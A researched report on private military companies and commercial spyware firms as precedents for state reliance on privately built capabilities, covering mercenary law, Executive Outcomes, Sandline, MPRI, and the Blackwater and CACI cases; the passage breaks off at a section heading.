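# Commercial Spyware and Private Military Companies as Precedents for Privately Built Strategic Capabilities

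## Private suppliers of coercion and the states behind them

Private military companies and commercial spyware firms sell coercive capability, the means to force, spy on or harm others. Military companies supply people, who may fight, train soldiers, guard convoys or question prisoners. Spyware firms supply software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. Both industries depend largely on money from governments, which also license the firms, deny knowing them and sometimes blacklist them.

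In 2026 a similar relationship in artificial intelligence came into dispute. In March the US Defense Department designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026) treats the dispute as part of a wider shift in which companies have come to hold technology, data and talent that armies and intelligence services need. States have faced a version of this problem with military companies and spyware firms since the 1990s.

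### What the firms sell and who buys it

McFate (2019), in *Mercenaries and War*, describes a wide range of customers for armed force. The United Arab Emirates hired 1,800 Latin American veterans to fight the Houthis in Yemen. Nigeria secretly hired a company with its own special-forces teams and helicopter gunships to fight the Islamist group Boko Haram. Shipping lines carry armed contractors in pirate waters, mining companies and aid organisations hire guards, and a firm called Malhama Tactical works only for jihadists. However, Habtom (2023), in *Are State-Owned Military Companies the Future?*, notes that contractors often work as guards rather than combatants, and that few buyers other than national governments can afford a large force. States have also usually trained the men and supplied the weapons. Habtom considers the companies private because of who owns them and who collects the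 dividends.

Spyware has a narrower range of customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, estimated in 2023 that over 80 countries had bought it in the previous decade, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. In April 2026 the centre put the number of countries with intrusion software at about 100, according to UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, which cites Politico. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a country can have such software without having bought it. The Record reported that some of the buyers in the 2023 estimate used the tools for ordinary police work, while others targeted journalists, activists, dissidents and foreign officials.

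### Why a state hires

The oldest reason states hire private forces is cost. McFate compares a standing army to a private jet and a hired force to a plane ticket, which is cheaper for anyone who seldom flies. Habtom puts the cost of training one US Army recruit at $55,000 to $74,000. A company avoids that cost by hiring veterans, and it can save more by hiring them from poorer countries. Part of the saving is illusory, because some state paid for the veterans' training, and an army that loses soldiers to contractors has to recruit replacements.

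A supplier's speed and skill matter more when the buyer could not do the job at all. In McFate's telling, the company in Nigeria drove Boko Haram out in a few weeks, after the Nigerian army had failed for six years. A government with no hackers of its own similarly needs a supplier for spyware. The NCSC judged some commercial products as effective as tools that states had built for themselves, according to the IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says*.

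Governments also have domestic political reasons to use contractors. Soldiers' deaths erode support for a war, and Habtom expects contractors to relieve some of that pressure, especially in distant conflicts that the press seldom covers. A government that sends a company may also avoid the parliamentary vote or debate that sending troops would bring. Kris mentions a body of scholarship on the worry that states evade accountability by outsourcing security work.

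Abroad, the corresponding advantage is plausible deniability, which lets a state deny responsibility for an act it ordered, paid for or allowed. Habtom finds that governments would lose this ambiguity if they replaced private companies with state-owned ones, even though state-owned companies would be easier to command. The excuse is legally weak. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries for 16 years, argued in a final report of 2003, reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that international law tolerates indirect intervention no more than direct intervention, so hiring others to intervene does not mitigate a state's responsibility.

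### Who is a mercenary

In common speech a mercenary is any hired fighter. The treaty definition is far narrower. It stands in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977, and a person has to meet all six of its conditions:

1. Someone recruited the person, locally or abroad, specially to fight in an armed conflict.
2. The person does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities.
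3. The person fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised pay substantially above that of its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
4. The person holds the nationality of none of the warring parties and does not live on land that one of them controls.
5. The person does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
6. No outside state has sent the person on official duty as a member of its own armed forces.

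Fallah (2006), in *Corporate actors*, calls it virtually impossible to find anyone who fits the protocol's definition of a mercenary. The protocol covers only international armed conflicts, which excludes many contractors, because a company that fights rebels for a government is usually in a civil war. Others may fail one of the definition's criteria. A convoy guard was not recruited to fight, an instructor or interrogator may never take a direct part in hostilities, and an American contractor in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a national of a party to the conflict. The pay test is also harder to meet than it looks, because the treaty compares a fighter's pay with that of the hiring side's own soldiers. McFate reports that the Emirates paid their Latin American recruits two to four times their old salaries, but four times a Colombian army wage may not exceed an Emirati one. The ICRC notes that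 a neutral national who joins a party's armed forces is not a mercenary, so a government can keep its foreign fighters outside the definition by enlisting them.

The motive requirement is also a problem, because a court would have to establish why somebody fought. In 1976, before the article existed, a British committee under Lord Diplock objected to using motive and wanted to define mercenaries only "by reference to what they do".

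Even someone who meets every condition of the mercenary definition loses little. Under Article 47, a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. But Article 43 of the same protocol defines combatants as members of a party's armed forces, whom the definition's fifth condition excludes. So the article, as Fallah points out, takes away a status that the person never had, and captured mercenaries keep the protocol's basic guarantees of humane treatment and a fair trial. This was largely deliberate. Nigeria proposed the provision, African and socialist states pressed for it, and the other delegations agreed to a text that would apply to almost nobody. Australia's delegation said it could not have voted for the text.

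Two later treaties do make mercenary activity a crime, one by the Organization of African Unity (1977) and one by the United Nations (1989). The UN convention also counts as mercenaries people hired to overthrow a government or break up a state outside any war, and it makes recruiting, using, financing or training mercenaries an offence. It entered into force only in 2001 and had 32 parties at the start of 2010. Prosecutors have seldom used such laws. The press knew Bob Denard as a mercenary for his part in four attempted coups in the Comoros, but a French court convicted him in 2006 of belonging to a gang that conspired to commit a crime.

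No treaty defines "private military contractor". McFate considers the term a euphemism and defines a mercenary as any armed civilian paid to do military work in a foreign conflict zone, whoever the client is. His definition fits ordinary usage better than Article 47's does, but no court can apply it. In practice, contracts, national law and licences restrain private military companies, and later international texts such as the Montreux Document start from the duties of states.

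### How spyware works, and what a licence adds

Spyware is easier to define. DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes it as software that gives unauthorised remote access to an internet-connected device, for surveillance or to extract data. It gets in through a mistake in ordinary software. For example, a messaging app might open each incoming picture to show a preview, and an error in that code could let a specially built picture make the phone run hidden instructions. If the app's maker does not know about the error, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

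A spyware firm finds such a flaw or buys it from someone who has. Its engineers then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run the firm's own instructions on the phone. Because phones isolate each app from the rest of the system, the engineers often need further flaws to reach the whole device. The exploit then installs the spyware, which can copy messages and photographs, track the phone's location or switch on the microphone. The spyware sends what it collects to the client. Encrypted messaging does not protect the victim, because the spyware reads messages on the phone itself, where they are already in plain text.

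Unlike older attacks, which required the victim to tap a link, a zero-click attack requires no action from the phone's owner, so being careful does not prevent it. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026), German officials reported attacks of this type in November 2026, and Apple had alerted people including members of parliament, but nobody had confirmed an infection.

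The exploits that spyware relies on do not last long. Once Apple or Google finds and fixes the flaw, the exploit stops working on updated phones, so a client needs a continuing supply of new ones. This dependence gives the vendor leverage over the client that a rifle seller lacks, and it gives the vendor's home state leverage too.

Home states usually control these sales through export licences, which permit a firm to sell a controlled product or service abroad. To get one, the firm typically has to tell the authorities what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. The state can refuse a licence, and it can usually suspend or withdraw one it has granted. Licences often carry conditions, such as a promise from the buyer to use the product only against serious crime and terrorism and not to pass it on. The state learns who the customers are, but a licence alone does not show whose phones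 they break into.

### Four things a state can do with such a firm

Licensing is one of four courses open to a state, and the others need no permit system at all.

- It can license the firm, which makes the sale lawful and gives the home state a say over who buys.
- It can use the firm, as a paying client that gets a capability it lacks or would rather not be seen to own.
- It can disown the firm, as Russia did for years with the Wagner Group before President Putin acknowledged having funded it.
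- It can sanction the firm, by cutting it off from money, technology or customers.

One state may take several approaches to these suppliers at once, and two states may treat the same company in opposite ways. One weakness of sanctions is that they restrict a supplier without reducing demand. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that US blacklisting drove the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group to the brink of bankruptcy, but governments turned to other vendors, and Cytrox's Predator became a favourite. Two earlier vendors, FinFisher and Hacking Team, went out of business, but the market kept growing, according to Lawfare.

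### Competence against control

Anyone who hires an expert faces what economists call the principal–agent problem: the agent knows more about the work than the principal who hired them, and has different goals. A military company paid a monthly fee has little reason to finish a war. Spyware involves more parties, each with its own goal. A home state permits a sale for counter-terrorism, the firm wants revenue, and the client may want to read an opposition leader's messages. Kris adds that traditional arms makers tend to comply with the US government's wishes because they earn their money from it and the foreign militaries it approves, whereas technology companies with civilian and foreign customers can afford to refuse.

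The textbook ways to control a private partner are monitoring, penalties and payment by result. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that tight control of this kind reduces the partner's independent expertise and efficiency, which were the state's reasons for using it. No state can maximize both competence and control, they argue, because highly able partners are hard to control and the weak partners that are easy to control are of little use. They take this idea from a general theory of indirect government and add a prediction about whether a state will favor competence or control.

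State control can take four forms. Two rely on rules for private firms and two on the state's own capacities, and in each pair one works by command and the other by inducement. Which form prevails depends on two pressures. Fast technological change led by private firms leaves officials without enough knowledge and encourages them to give the firms more freedom. Strong rivalry with another power makes officials less willing to tolerate a firm's independence and more willing to spend on the state's own capacities.

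| Mode of control | What the state does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | When it prevailed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own capacities with those of firms | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes, with little monitoring and no enforcement | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds in-house capability so that it can do without the firms | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
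| Hard regulation | Relies on firms but binds them with strict rules, oversight and sanctions | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

The last column comes from their only test, a history of US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They measure rivalry partly by military budgets. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. For technology, they look at patents and the computing power used to train AI models. The predicted mode appears in all four periods, and it follows these pressures better than changes of party in the White House. The theory also predicts that no mode will last, because each leaves policymakers short of either competence or control, and none of them did.

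Four periods in one country are thin evidence, though, and some of the coding is debatable. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in the mid to late 2010s as only moderate, largely because patent numbers levelled off, even though deep learning spread through the industry in those years. Much of their evidence for hard regulation in the 2020s consists of measures against China, such as the ban on exporting AI chips and the rules against Chinese drones. These measures did bind American sellers, but they fall some way short of direct oversight of the firms that develop military AI.

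Johansen and Kruck expect their theory to hold only for advanced democracies that have capable firms of their own and want to control them. They accept that the trade-off disappears where a state lacks either the firms or the wish to control them. Many governments that buy spyware are in that position. They rely on a foreign supplier that they can neither regulate nor replace, and any control over the sale lies with the supplier's home state.

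## Executive Outcomes, Sandline and MPRI: military companies of the 1990s

South Africa had no law on the sale of military services when Executive Outcomes (EO), a company based in Pretoria, went to war in Angola in 1993. Its founder, Eeben Barlow, had been an officer in 32 Battalion, a unit the apartheid government often used to support the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. EO recruited heavily from that battalion and other apartheid-era units, and its client in Angola was the government these soldiers had fought against.

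### Angola, 1993 to 1996

The first job was to recover oil installations at Soyo, a coastal town that UNITA had overrun. According to Cleary's *Angola*, the British businessman Anthony Buckingham reportedly asked Barlow for a team to do this. Between 80 and 100 EO men, backed by two Angolan battalions, captured Soyo in May 1993. UNITA retook the town after they left, but the government was impressed enough to sign a one-year, $40 million contract in September for EO to train 5,000 soldiers and 30 pilots and direct front-line operations.

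EO deployed about 500 men. Company spokesmen denied that the men fought, but EO pilots bombed UNITA-held towns, and a senior EO officer commanded at least one armoured assault. During 1994 the government recaptured Soyo, the Cafunfo diamond fields and the cities of Uíge and Huambo. The government and UNITA signed a peace agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, that November. EO formally withdrew in January 1996, after President Clinton put pressure on Angola's president.

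Angola also granted diamond concessions to Branch Energy, Buckingham's mining company. Cleary describes these concessions as further payment for EO's services. Buckingham told The Independent that the two firms did business together but had no corporate link.

UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, proposed a ceasefire on 11 August 1993, about a month before EO signed its contract, and UNITA declared one unilaterally on 20 September. The government ignored it and attacked. These dates count against EO's claim that its campaign forced Savimbi to negotiate. Cleary argues that EO helped to prolong the war because the government, which had sent negotiators as late as April, now thought it could win. The war killed perhaps 200,000 people in the following year. Cleary's argument is plausible, but EO was only one reason for the government's confidence, and Cleary does not assign it most of the blame. The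 UN Security Council also lifted its arms embargo on the government that September, and Angola had spent about $2 billion on new weapons by October 1994.

### Sierra Leone, 1995 to 1997

Sierra Leone's military government hired EO to fight the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) rebels because it could not rely on its own army. Many soldiers looted as the rebels did, and people called them "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night. The RUF, notorious for hacking off people's limbs, had shut down the mines that financed the state. By March 1995 it was less than 20 miles from the capital, Freetown, according to Africa Confidential. The government had earlier hired a company of Gurkha veterans, which left soon after the RUF killed its commander.

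According to Douglas in *Fighting for diamonds*, EO's contract was for 150 to 200 soldiers with helicopter support, at $2 million a month. The first 50 men arrived in May 1995. They gave some army companies a crash course and then led them against the rebels east of Freetown. The siege ended within ten days. About 200 rebels had died and more than 1,000 had deserted, most of whom the RUF had conscripted by force. In June the same combined force of EO and army troops retook the Kono diamond fields in a few days.

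EO found the rebels by intercepting their radio traffic, pinned them down with helicopter and mortar fire, and then landed assault troops. The RUF had an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 fighters but no effective defense against the helicopters, and its leader, Foday Sankoh, offered $25,000 to anyone who destroyed one. EO also trained and worked with the Kamajors, a militia of traditional hunters who knew the forest and hated the RUF. Although the army could capture mines, nobody trusted it to guard them, so EO held the mining areas itself and later handed them to an offshoot, LifeGuard.

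Sierra Leone's government had no cash, so it promised Executive Outcomes (EO) half the taxes from a titanium mine, Sierra Rutile, once the mine reopened. The mine never reopened, and the government paid nothing from May to November 1995. That December EO threatened to leave. The two sides agreed that the government owed $13.5 million, but Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, the civilian president who won the 1996 election, cut the monthly fee to $1.2 million, then $900,000, then $700,000. By EO's count, it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million due. The government had the stronger bargaining position because a company that left was unlikely to recover its debts, whereas the principal–agent problem usually favours the expert over the client.

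Branch Energy's managers introduced EO to the government and negotiated its contract. At about the same time, Branch Energy obtained a 25-year lease on diamond deposits in Kono with potential reserves worth $1.2 billion. Douglas could not establish whether shares in Branch Energy served as security for EO's fees.

EO's victories pushed the RUF to sign a peace accord on 30 November 1996. The RUF insisted that EO leave, and the accord required the company to do so within five weeks of signing. EO pulled out in January 1997 and warned Kabbah that a coup would follow. On 25 May junior soldiers overthrew him, and the new junta invited the RUF into government.

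### Sandline's two affairs

Sandline International was a London company run by Tim Spicer, a former British army officer, and had close ties to EO and to Buckingham's mining interests. In January 1997 it signed a $36 million contract with Papua New Guinea, which had been fighting separatists on the island of Bougainville since the late 1980s. The war had closed the Panguna copper mine, once one of the country's main sources of revenue. Sandline was to train a special-forces unit, supply helicopters and weapons, and help retake the mine. The government paid half in advance, and Sandline brought in EO men to do much of the work. Sheppard, in *Foot Soldiers of the New World Order*, counts the operation as EO's first venture outside Africa.

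Sandline's deployment in Papua New Guinea lasted a few weeks. In March Brigadier General Jerry Singirok, who commanded the country's armed forces, had his soldiers detain Spicer and the other contractors, and demanded that Prime Minister Julius Chan resign. Singirok's troops were short of pay and equipment, while the government had paid Sandline $18 million. Chan dismissed Singirok, but soldiers and civilians surrounded parliament, and Chan stepped aside by the end of the month. The contractors left without having fought on Bougainville. Sandline then claimed the unpaid half of its fee, won in arbitration in 1998 and settled with the government the next year.

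By then Sandline was in trouble in Britain over an arms shipment to Sierra Leone. President Kabbah had fled to Guinea after the coup and asked the firm to help restore him to power. Rakesh Saxena, a banker wanted in Thailand for embezzlement, agreed to pay in return for mineral concessions. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Sierra Leone in October 1997, but Sandline went ahead, and 28 tons of small arms arrived from Bulgaria on 23 February 1998. Nigerian-led West African troops, who had already retaken Freetown, impounded the weapons.

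British customs began a criminal investigation. Sandline's lawyers replied with a list of meetings at which the firm had told British and American officials of its plans. They also said that Peter Penfold, the British High Commissioner to Sierra Leone, had suggested that Kabbah contact Sandline. Customs did not prosecute, and the government appointed Sir Thomas Legg to find out who had approved what.

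Hansard (1998) records the findings of Legg's inquiry as Foreign Secretary Robin Cook gave them to Parliament that July. The inquiry interviewed seven ministers and 49 officials, and found that no minister or Africa department official had encouraged or approved the shipment. Cook said Penfold, however, had given Sandline "a degree of approval for which he had no authority". The inquiry also blamed the Foreign Office for explaining the embargo badly, even though breaking it could mean seven years in prison. British officials had drafted the UN resolution to cover all sides, but Sandline had assumed that it exempted the elected government. UN lawyers later adopted a similar reading for the West African force.

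Cook treated the report as an acquittal, but Michael Howard, for the opposition, counted 30 specific criticisms of the Foreign Office in it. A parliamentary committee was harsher the following year. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), it criticised officials at every level for keeping Cook ignorant of the plans, and censured Penfold for exceeding his authority. Douglas states that the intelligence service MI6 encouraged Sandline to break the embargo, but he cites no evidence. On the public record, Sandline had some reason to think that Britain approved, but no written confirmation. Cook then forbade diplomats to meet private military companies without permission and required a written report of every meeting.

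### What Sierra Leone got for its money

Defenders of private force usually cite Sierra Leone first. A few hundred EO men, on a contract worth $35.3 million, relieved the capital, reopened the diamond fields and made an election possible. By the end of 1998, about 12,000 West African troops were losing ground to the same RUF rebels, who entered Freetown in January 1999. A UN force followed, and in May 2000 the RUF took some 500 of its peacekeepers captive before British troops intervened. The UN mission grew to about 17,500 soldiers, and the war did not end until 2002. A priest in the diamond town of Koidu told The Independent that the South Africans had saved the town, but South Africa's own foreign affairs chief called EO a "dangerous criminal and destructive force in Africa".

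The price comparison makes EO look better than it should. EO's men secured Freetown, the mines and some roads and towns, and left much of the countryside to the Kamajors, while the UN had to disarm fighters across the whole country. The contract price also leaves out whatever the mining leases were worth. And by arming one group of Sierra Leoneans against another, EO deepened a quarrel that continued after it left. The leaders of the 1997 coup justified their actions partly by the army's loss of standing to the Kamajors. A government that hires outsiders because it lacks a good army may provoke its own soldiers, as happened in a milder form in Papua New Guinea.

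The critics' case is also weak in one respect, because Sierra Leone's soldiers had overthrown governments in 1992 and January 1996, so EO did not make them disloyal. The evidence for EO's short-term success is strong. Douglas partly blames the vacuum EO left for the coup that followed its departure. A longer contract might well have delayed that coup, but Kabbah could not pay for one, and the RUF would not have signed a peace agreement that let EO stay. EO could defeat the rebels, but its 21 months in Sierra Leone had not produced the loyal army the country still needed.

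### MPRI and the American licence

An American company could not have relied on conversations with diplomats as Sandline did. US law treats training a foreign army as an export, much like selling it rifles, and requires a State Department licence. In the 1990s the department had to notify Congress only of service contracts worth $50 million or more.

Military Professional Resources Incorporated (MPRI), a Virginia company run by retired American generals, obtained such a licence for Croatia in 1994. Serb rebels had held a large part of the country since 1991, and the Croatian government wanted American help. But a UN arms embargo covered the whole of the former Yugoslavia, and the US government did not want to send its own military trainers. The Pentagon referred the Croatians to MPRI. The licensed programme consisted of courses on leadership, management and the role of an army in a democracy,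 officially to prepare Croatia for cooperation with NATO.

In August 1995, some months after the courses began, Croatia's army overran the rebel region of Krajina in about four days. Between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled. The attack was so much faster and better coordinated than Croatia's operations in 1991 that many observers suspected MPRI of teaching tactics, or even of helping to plan it. The company denied both. The contract, the licence and the classroom teaching are on record, but no published document shows that MPRI planned any part of the offensive. Croatia had also spent four years of war building an army and smuggling in weapons, which could explain much of the improvement. There is no record of what the instructors told Croatian officers outside the syllabus, and licensing gives the State Department no sure way to find out.

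The benefit to Washington is clearer. The licence allowed the United States to strengthen a partner against the Serbs without sending troops or openly breaching neutrality, and Croatia paid for it. In 1996, after the Dayton agreement ended the war in neighbouring Bosnia, MPRI trained the army of the Bosniak–Croat federation, again in line with US policy. The department could also refuse a licence, as it did in 1998 when MPRI sought to work for the dictatorship in Equatorial Guinea. It refused on human rights grounds but relented after the company lobbied. Israel later used spyware licences in a similar way.

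### South Africa's ban

South Africa tried to stop the trade with its Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998, which forbids mercenary activity, meaning combat for private gain, and recruiting, training or financing people for it. Anyone who wants to give other military help, such as advice or training, to a party in a foreign conflict needs permission from a government committee on arms control. EO closed at the end of 1998.

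The law has been much less effective against individuals. Bosch (2018), in *South Africans offering Foreign Military Assistance Abroad*, found that fewer than a handful of people and companies had ever applied for permission. She gives no total for prosecutions but describes very few, almost all of which ended in plea bargains with suspended sentences and fines of 10,000 to 200,000 rand. One case that went to trial concerned an alleged plot against the president of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The number of accused fell from 20 to five for lack of evidence, and those five were acquitted because the police had relied on an unlawful trap. In 2015 Barlow and other EO veterans joined the campaign against Boko Haram in Nigeria that McFate admires, without the committee's permission.

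Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, after South Africans took part in a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea. The law, as quoted in the Institute for Security Studies' *Fugitive Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and the South African Mercenaries*, forbids fighting for private gain anywhere in the world and taking any part in starting or furthering an armed conflict, coup or rebellion. It would give South African courts jurisdiction over citizens' offences abroad. The president signed it in November 2007, but it never came into force. In 2013 a minister blamed the delay on unfinished regulations, and in 2026 LawLibrary's online copy of the act, *Prohibition of Mercenary Activities and Regulation of Certain Activities* (2007), was still labelled "Uncommenced".

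Prosecutors therefore still use the 1998 act, lately against recruits for Russia's war in Ukraine. Police arrested Tafadzwa Sithole, an unemployed Zimbabwean student, at Johannesburg's airport on 8 November, and he received a five-year suspended sentence after pleading guilty (ABC News, *South Africa convicts Zimbabwean who tried to travel to Russia to fight against Ukraine*, 2026). By 2 December, three of the five Zimbabweans in the case had pleaded guilty (New Zimbabwe, *Three Zimbabweans plead guilty to Russia-Ukraine war recruitment*, 2026). Sithole had agreed to enlist in Russia's armed forces, so he would not have been a mercenary under Article 47.

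## Blackwater and CACI in Iraq: legal liability for contractors' abuses

The United States sent far more contractors to Iraq than Executive Outcomes ever employed, and for several years it was unclear which court, if any, could try them. Human Rights Watch (2008) counted about 48,000 employees of private security contractors there, out of more than 100,000 contractors. Two firms became test cases: Blackwater, whose guards shot civilians in a Baghdad traffic circle in 2007, and CACI, which supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison.

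### Immunity in Iraq and gaps in American law

Iraqi courts could do little about contractors' abuses because of Order 17, a decree by the US-led occupation government. The revised order, issued on 27 June 2004, the day before that government handed over power, made foreign contractors immune from arrest, detention, and criminal or civil proceedings in Iraq for anything they did under the terms of their contracts (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004).

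This immunity did not cover acts outside the contract, the contractor's "sending state" could waive it in writing, and that state's own courts could still act. However, the sending state, which was usually the client, controlled each of these limits. If it certified that a contractor had acted under the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept this as conclusive. The decree stayed in force after the occupation because Iraq's transitional law preserved it until new legislation replaced it. Contractors working for US forces became subject to Iraqi criminal law only in January 2009, under an agreement between the US and Iraqi governments.

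Soldiers had an even broader immunity from Iraqi courts, but the army could court-martial them. For civilians, American prosecutors had the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) of 2000, which lets federal courts try people who commit serious crimes abroad while working for or accompanying the armed forces. At first the act covered only Defense Department contractors. The army had obtained CACI's interrogators through an Interior Department contract, so it was doubtful whether the act applied to them. In October 2004 Congress extended it to contractors of other agencies, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission overseas. Blackwater guarded diplomats for the State Department, so it was debatable whether the act covered its guards. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in October 2007, but the Senate never voted on it.

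Congress had also tried to bring contractors under military law. Courts-martial could already try civilians accompanying the forces "in time of war", but a military court ruled in 1970 that this meant a war declared by Congress, and Congress has declared none since 1942. In October 2006 an amendment added "contingency operations", a term that covers Iraq and most other modern deployments. Prosecutors have rarely used it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1957 that the military could not try soldiers' wives for murder because they had a right to a jury, and an American contractor could make the same objection. The first civilian convicted under the amendment, in 2008, was an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter sentenced to five months over a stabbing. The highest military appeals court upheld his conviction partly because he was not a US citizen.

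### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a Blackwater convoy drove into Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, after a car bomb exploded near a US official elsewhere in the city. The guards fired machine guns and grenade launchers into the traffic. Human Rights Watch put the number of dead at 17, all civilians. A medical student driving a white Kia and his mother beside him were among the first killed. The guards said they thought the car was a bomb and that they had come under fire. FBI agents concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified.

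The State Department, Blackwater's client, questioned the guards before the FBI did. Its investigators told them they would lose their jobs if they didn't give statements, and promised that nobody would use the statements to prosecute them. The US Constitution bars prosecutors from using compelled statements or evidence derived from them. One guard pleaded guilty and prosecutors charged five others in December 2008. A year later, Judge Ricardo Urbina dismissed the case because the prosecutors and some of their witnesses had drawn on the statements. An appeals court revived it in 2011, ruling that Urbina should have separated the tainted evidence from the rest.

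Prosecutors dropped the charges against one of the five. They had missed the deadline for charging another, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter, so they charged him with murder, which has no deadline. In October 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and of using machine guns in a violent crime. The firearms offence carried a minimum of 30 years. The judge sentenced Slatten to life and the other three to 30 years and a day.

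The guards appealed, arguing that MEJA did not apply to State Department contractors. The appeals court disagreed in 2017, because Blackwater's work freed soldiers who would otherwise have escorted the diplomats. But it found the 30-year sentences cruel and unusual, because Congress had aimed that penalty at criminals who choose to carry machine guns, and the government had required the guards to carry theirs. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten, because his jury had not heard a co-defendant's statement that he himself had fired first. Slatten's second trial ended with a deadlocked jury and his third with another murder conviction. In 2019 he again received a life sentence, and the other three received between about 12 and a half and 15 years.

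President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. The White House cited their military service and prosecutors' disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. The UN's working group on mercenaries said the pardons violated US obligations under international law because the Geneva Conventions require states to punish war crimes. The case had shown that MEJA could be used to convict contractors, though it took seven years and the first attempt collapsed. But neither Iraq nor the victims' families had a say in the pardons. Some of the families had sued Blackwater, which settled several cases in 2010 for undisclosed sums.

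### Abu Ghraib and the suit against CACI

CACI's interrogators arrived at Abu Ghraib, a prison west of Baghdad, in September 2003. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report April 2026* (2026), the company learned in October that detainees were being abused and did nothing to stop it. The abuse continued until December and included sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026) reports that US military investigators concluded CACI employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners. The army court-martialled some of the soldiers, but no CACI employee faced criminal charges.

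In 2008 former detainees sued CACI in Virginia, where it is based. The three whose claims reached trial were a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist. CACI denied complicity and argued that the army had controlled its interrogators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI*. The detainees' original 20 claims shrank to two, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Conspiracy makes each participant responsible for what the others do under a shared plan, so the plaintiffs could hold CACI liable for its employees' part in the plan even though they had never identified the soldiers who abused them.

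The first trial, in April 2024, ended with a deadlocked jury. In November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. On 12 March 2026 the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld the award by two votes to one.

### The contractor's defences

CACI had raised nearly every defence available to a military contractor. One was derivative immunity, which dates from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River under military orders had washed away part of somebody's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because it had done only what the government had validly authorised. Without this rule, a plaintiff could get round the government's immunity by suing the contractor that carried out its orders.

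Nobody had validly authorised torture, which is the obvious objection to this defence. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) explains that CACI never argued that the government had approved the specific acts, and that the court considered this omission enough to defeat the defence. To use the defence, a contractor has to show that it followed orders, which means linking its client to the abuse. Some of the abuse was partly authorised, because the US commander in Iraq had approved some use of dogs and stress positions in September 2003, though he narrowed the approval a month later. But an order to torture would not have been valid, since torture abroad is a federal crime.

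The government-contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required such a hatch. Since the government is immune from suits over its discretionary choices, the Supreme Court did not want state juries to punish a manufacturer for carrying one out. A supplier of military equipment therefore escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

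1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This defence applies more readily to equipment than to people's conduct, because an interrogation contract does not specify each act in the way a blueprint specifies each part. It also fails where the government left the choice to the supplier. The Supreme Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can provide that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the defence does not protect it if it leaves the feature out.

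In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington extended Boyle's reasoning to the battlefield. Other Abu Ghraib detainees had sued CACI and Titan, which supplied interpreters, under state law. The court dismissed their claims by two votes to one. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the government, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. The majority inferred from this exclusion a federal policy that state injury law should not apply on the battlefield at all. It concluded that federal law preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim whenever a contractor is integrated into combat activities and the military retains command.

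The rule was meant to prevent lawsuits from drawing commanders into court and making contractors hesitate in a war zone. But it protected contractors even when they disobeyed the military. Judge Merrick Garland objected in dissent that Congress knew how to shield contractors when it wanted to and had not done so here. The rule did not block the Virginia plaintiffs' surviving claims, because those claims rested on federal law and the Richmond court held that *Saleh* preempted only state-law claims.

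CACI also relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to Congress and the president. Judges lack the information and authority to decide how an army should run a war, and a suit over interrogations might require them to do so. The Richmond court answered that courts may have to avoid judging whether a military decision was reasonable, but they can decide whether conduct was lawful, and the jury had found CACI's conduct unlawful. This distinction works well for torture, which no commander has discretion to order. It would help less in a case about a convoy guard who misjudged a threat while following military rules on when to shoot.

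CACI also argued that state secrets had kept it from defending itself, but the judges found that secrecy had not prevented it from contesting either the abuse or its own role. They also found enough evidence that CACI could control its own employees, though the company claimed that the army had controlled them.

### What *Hencely* changed

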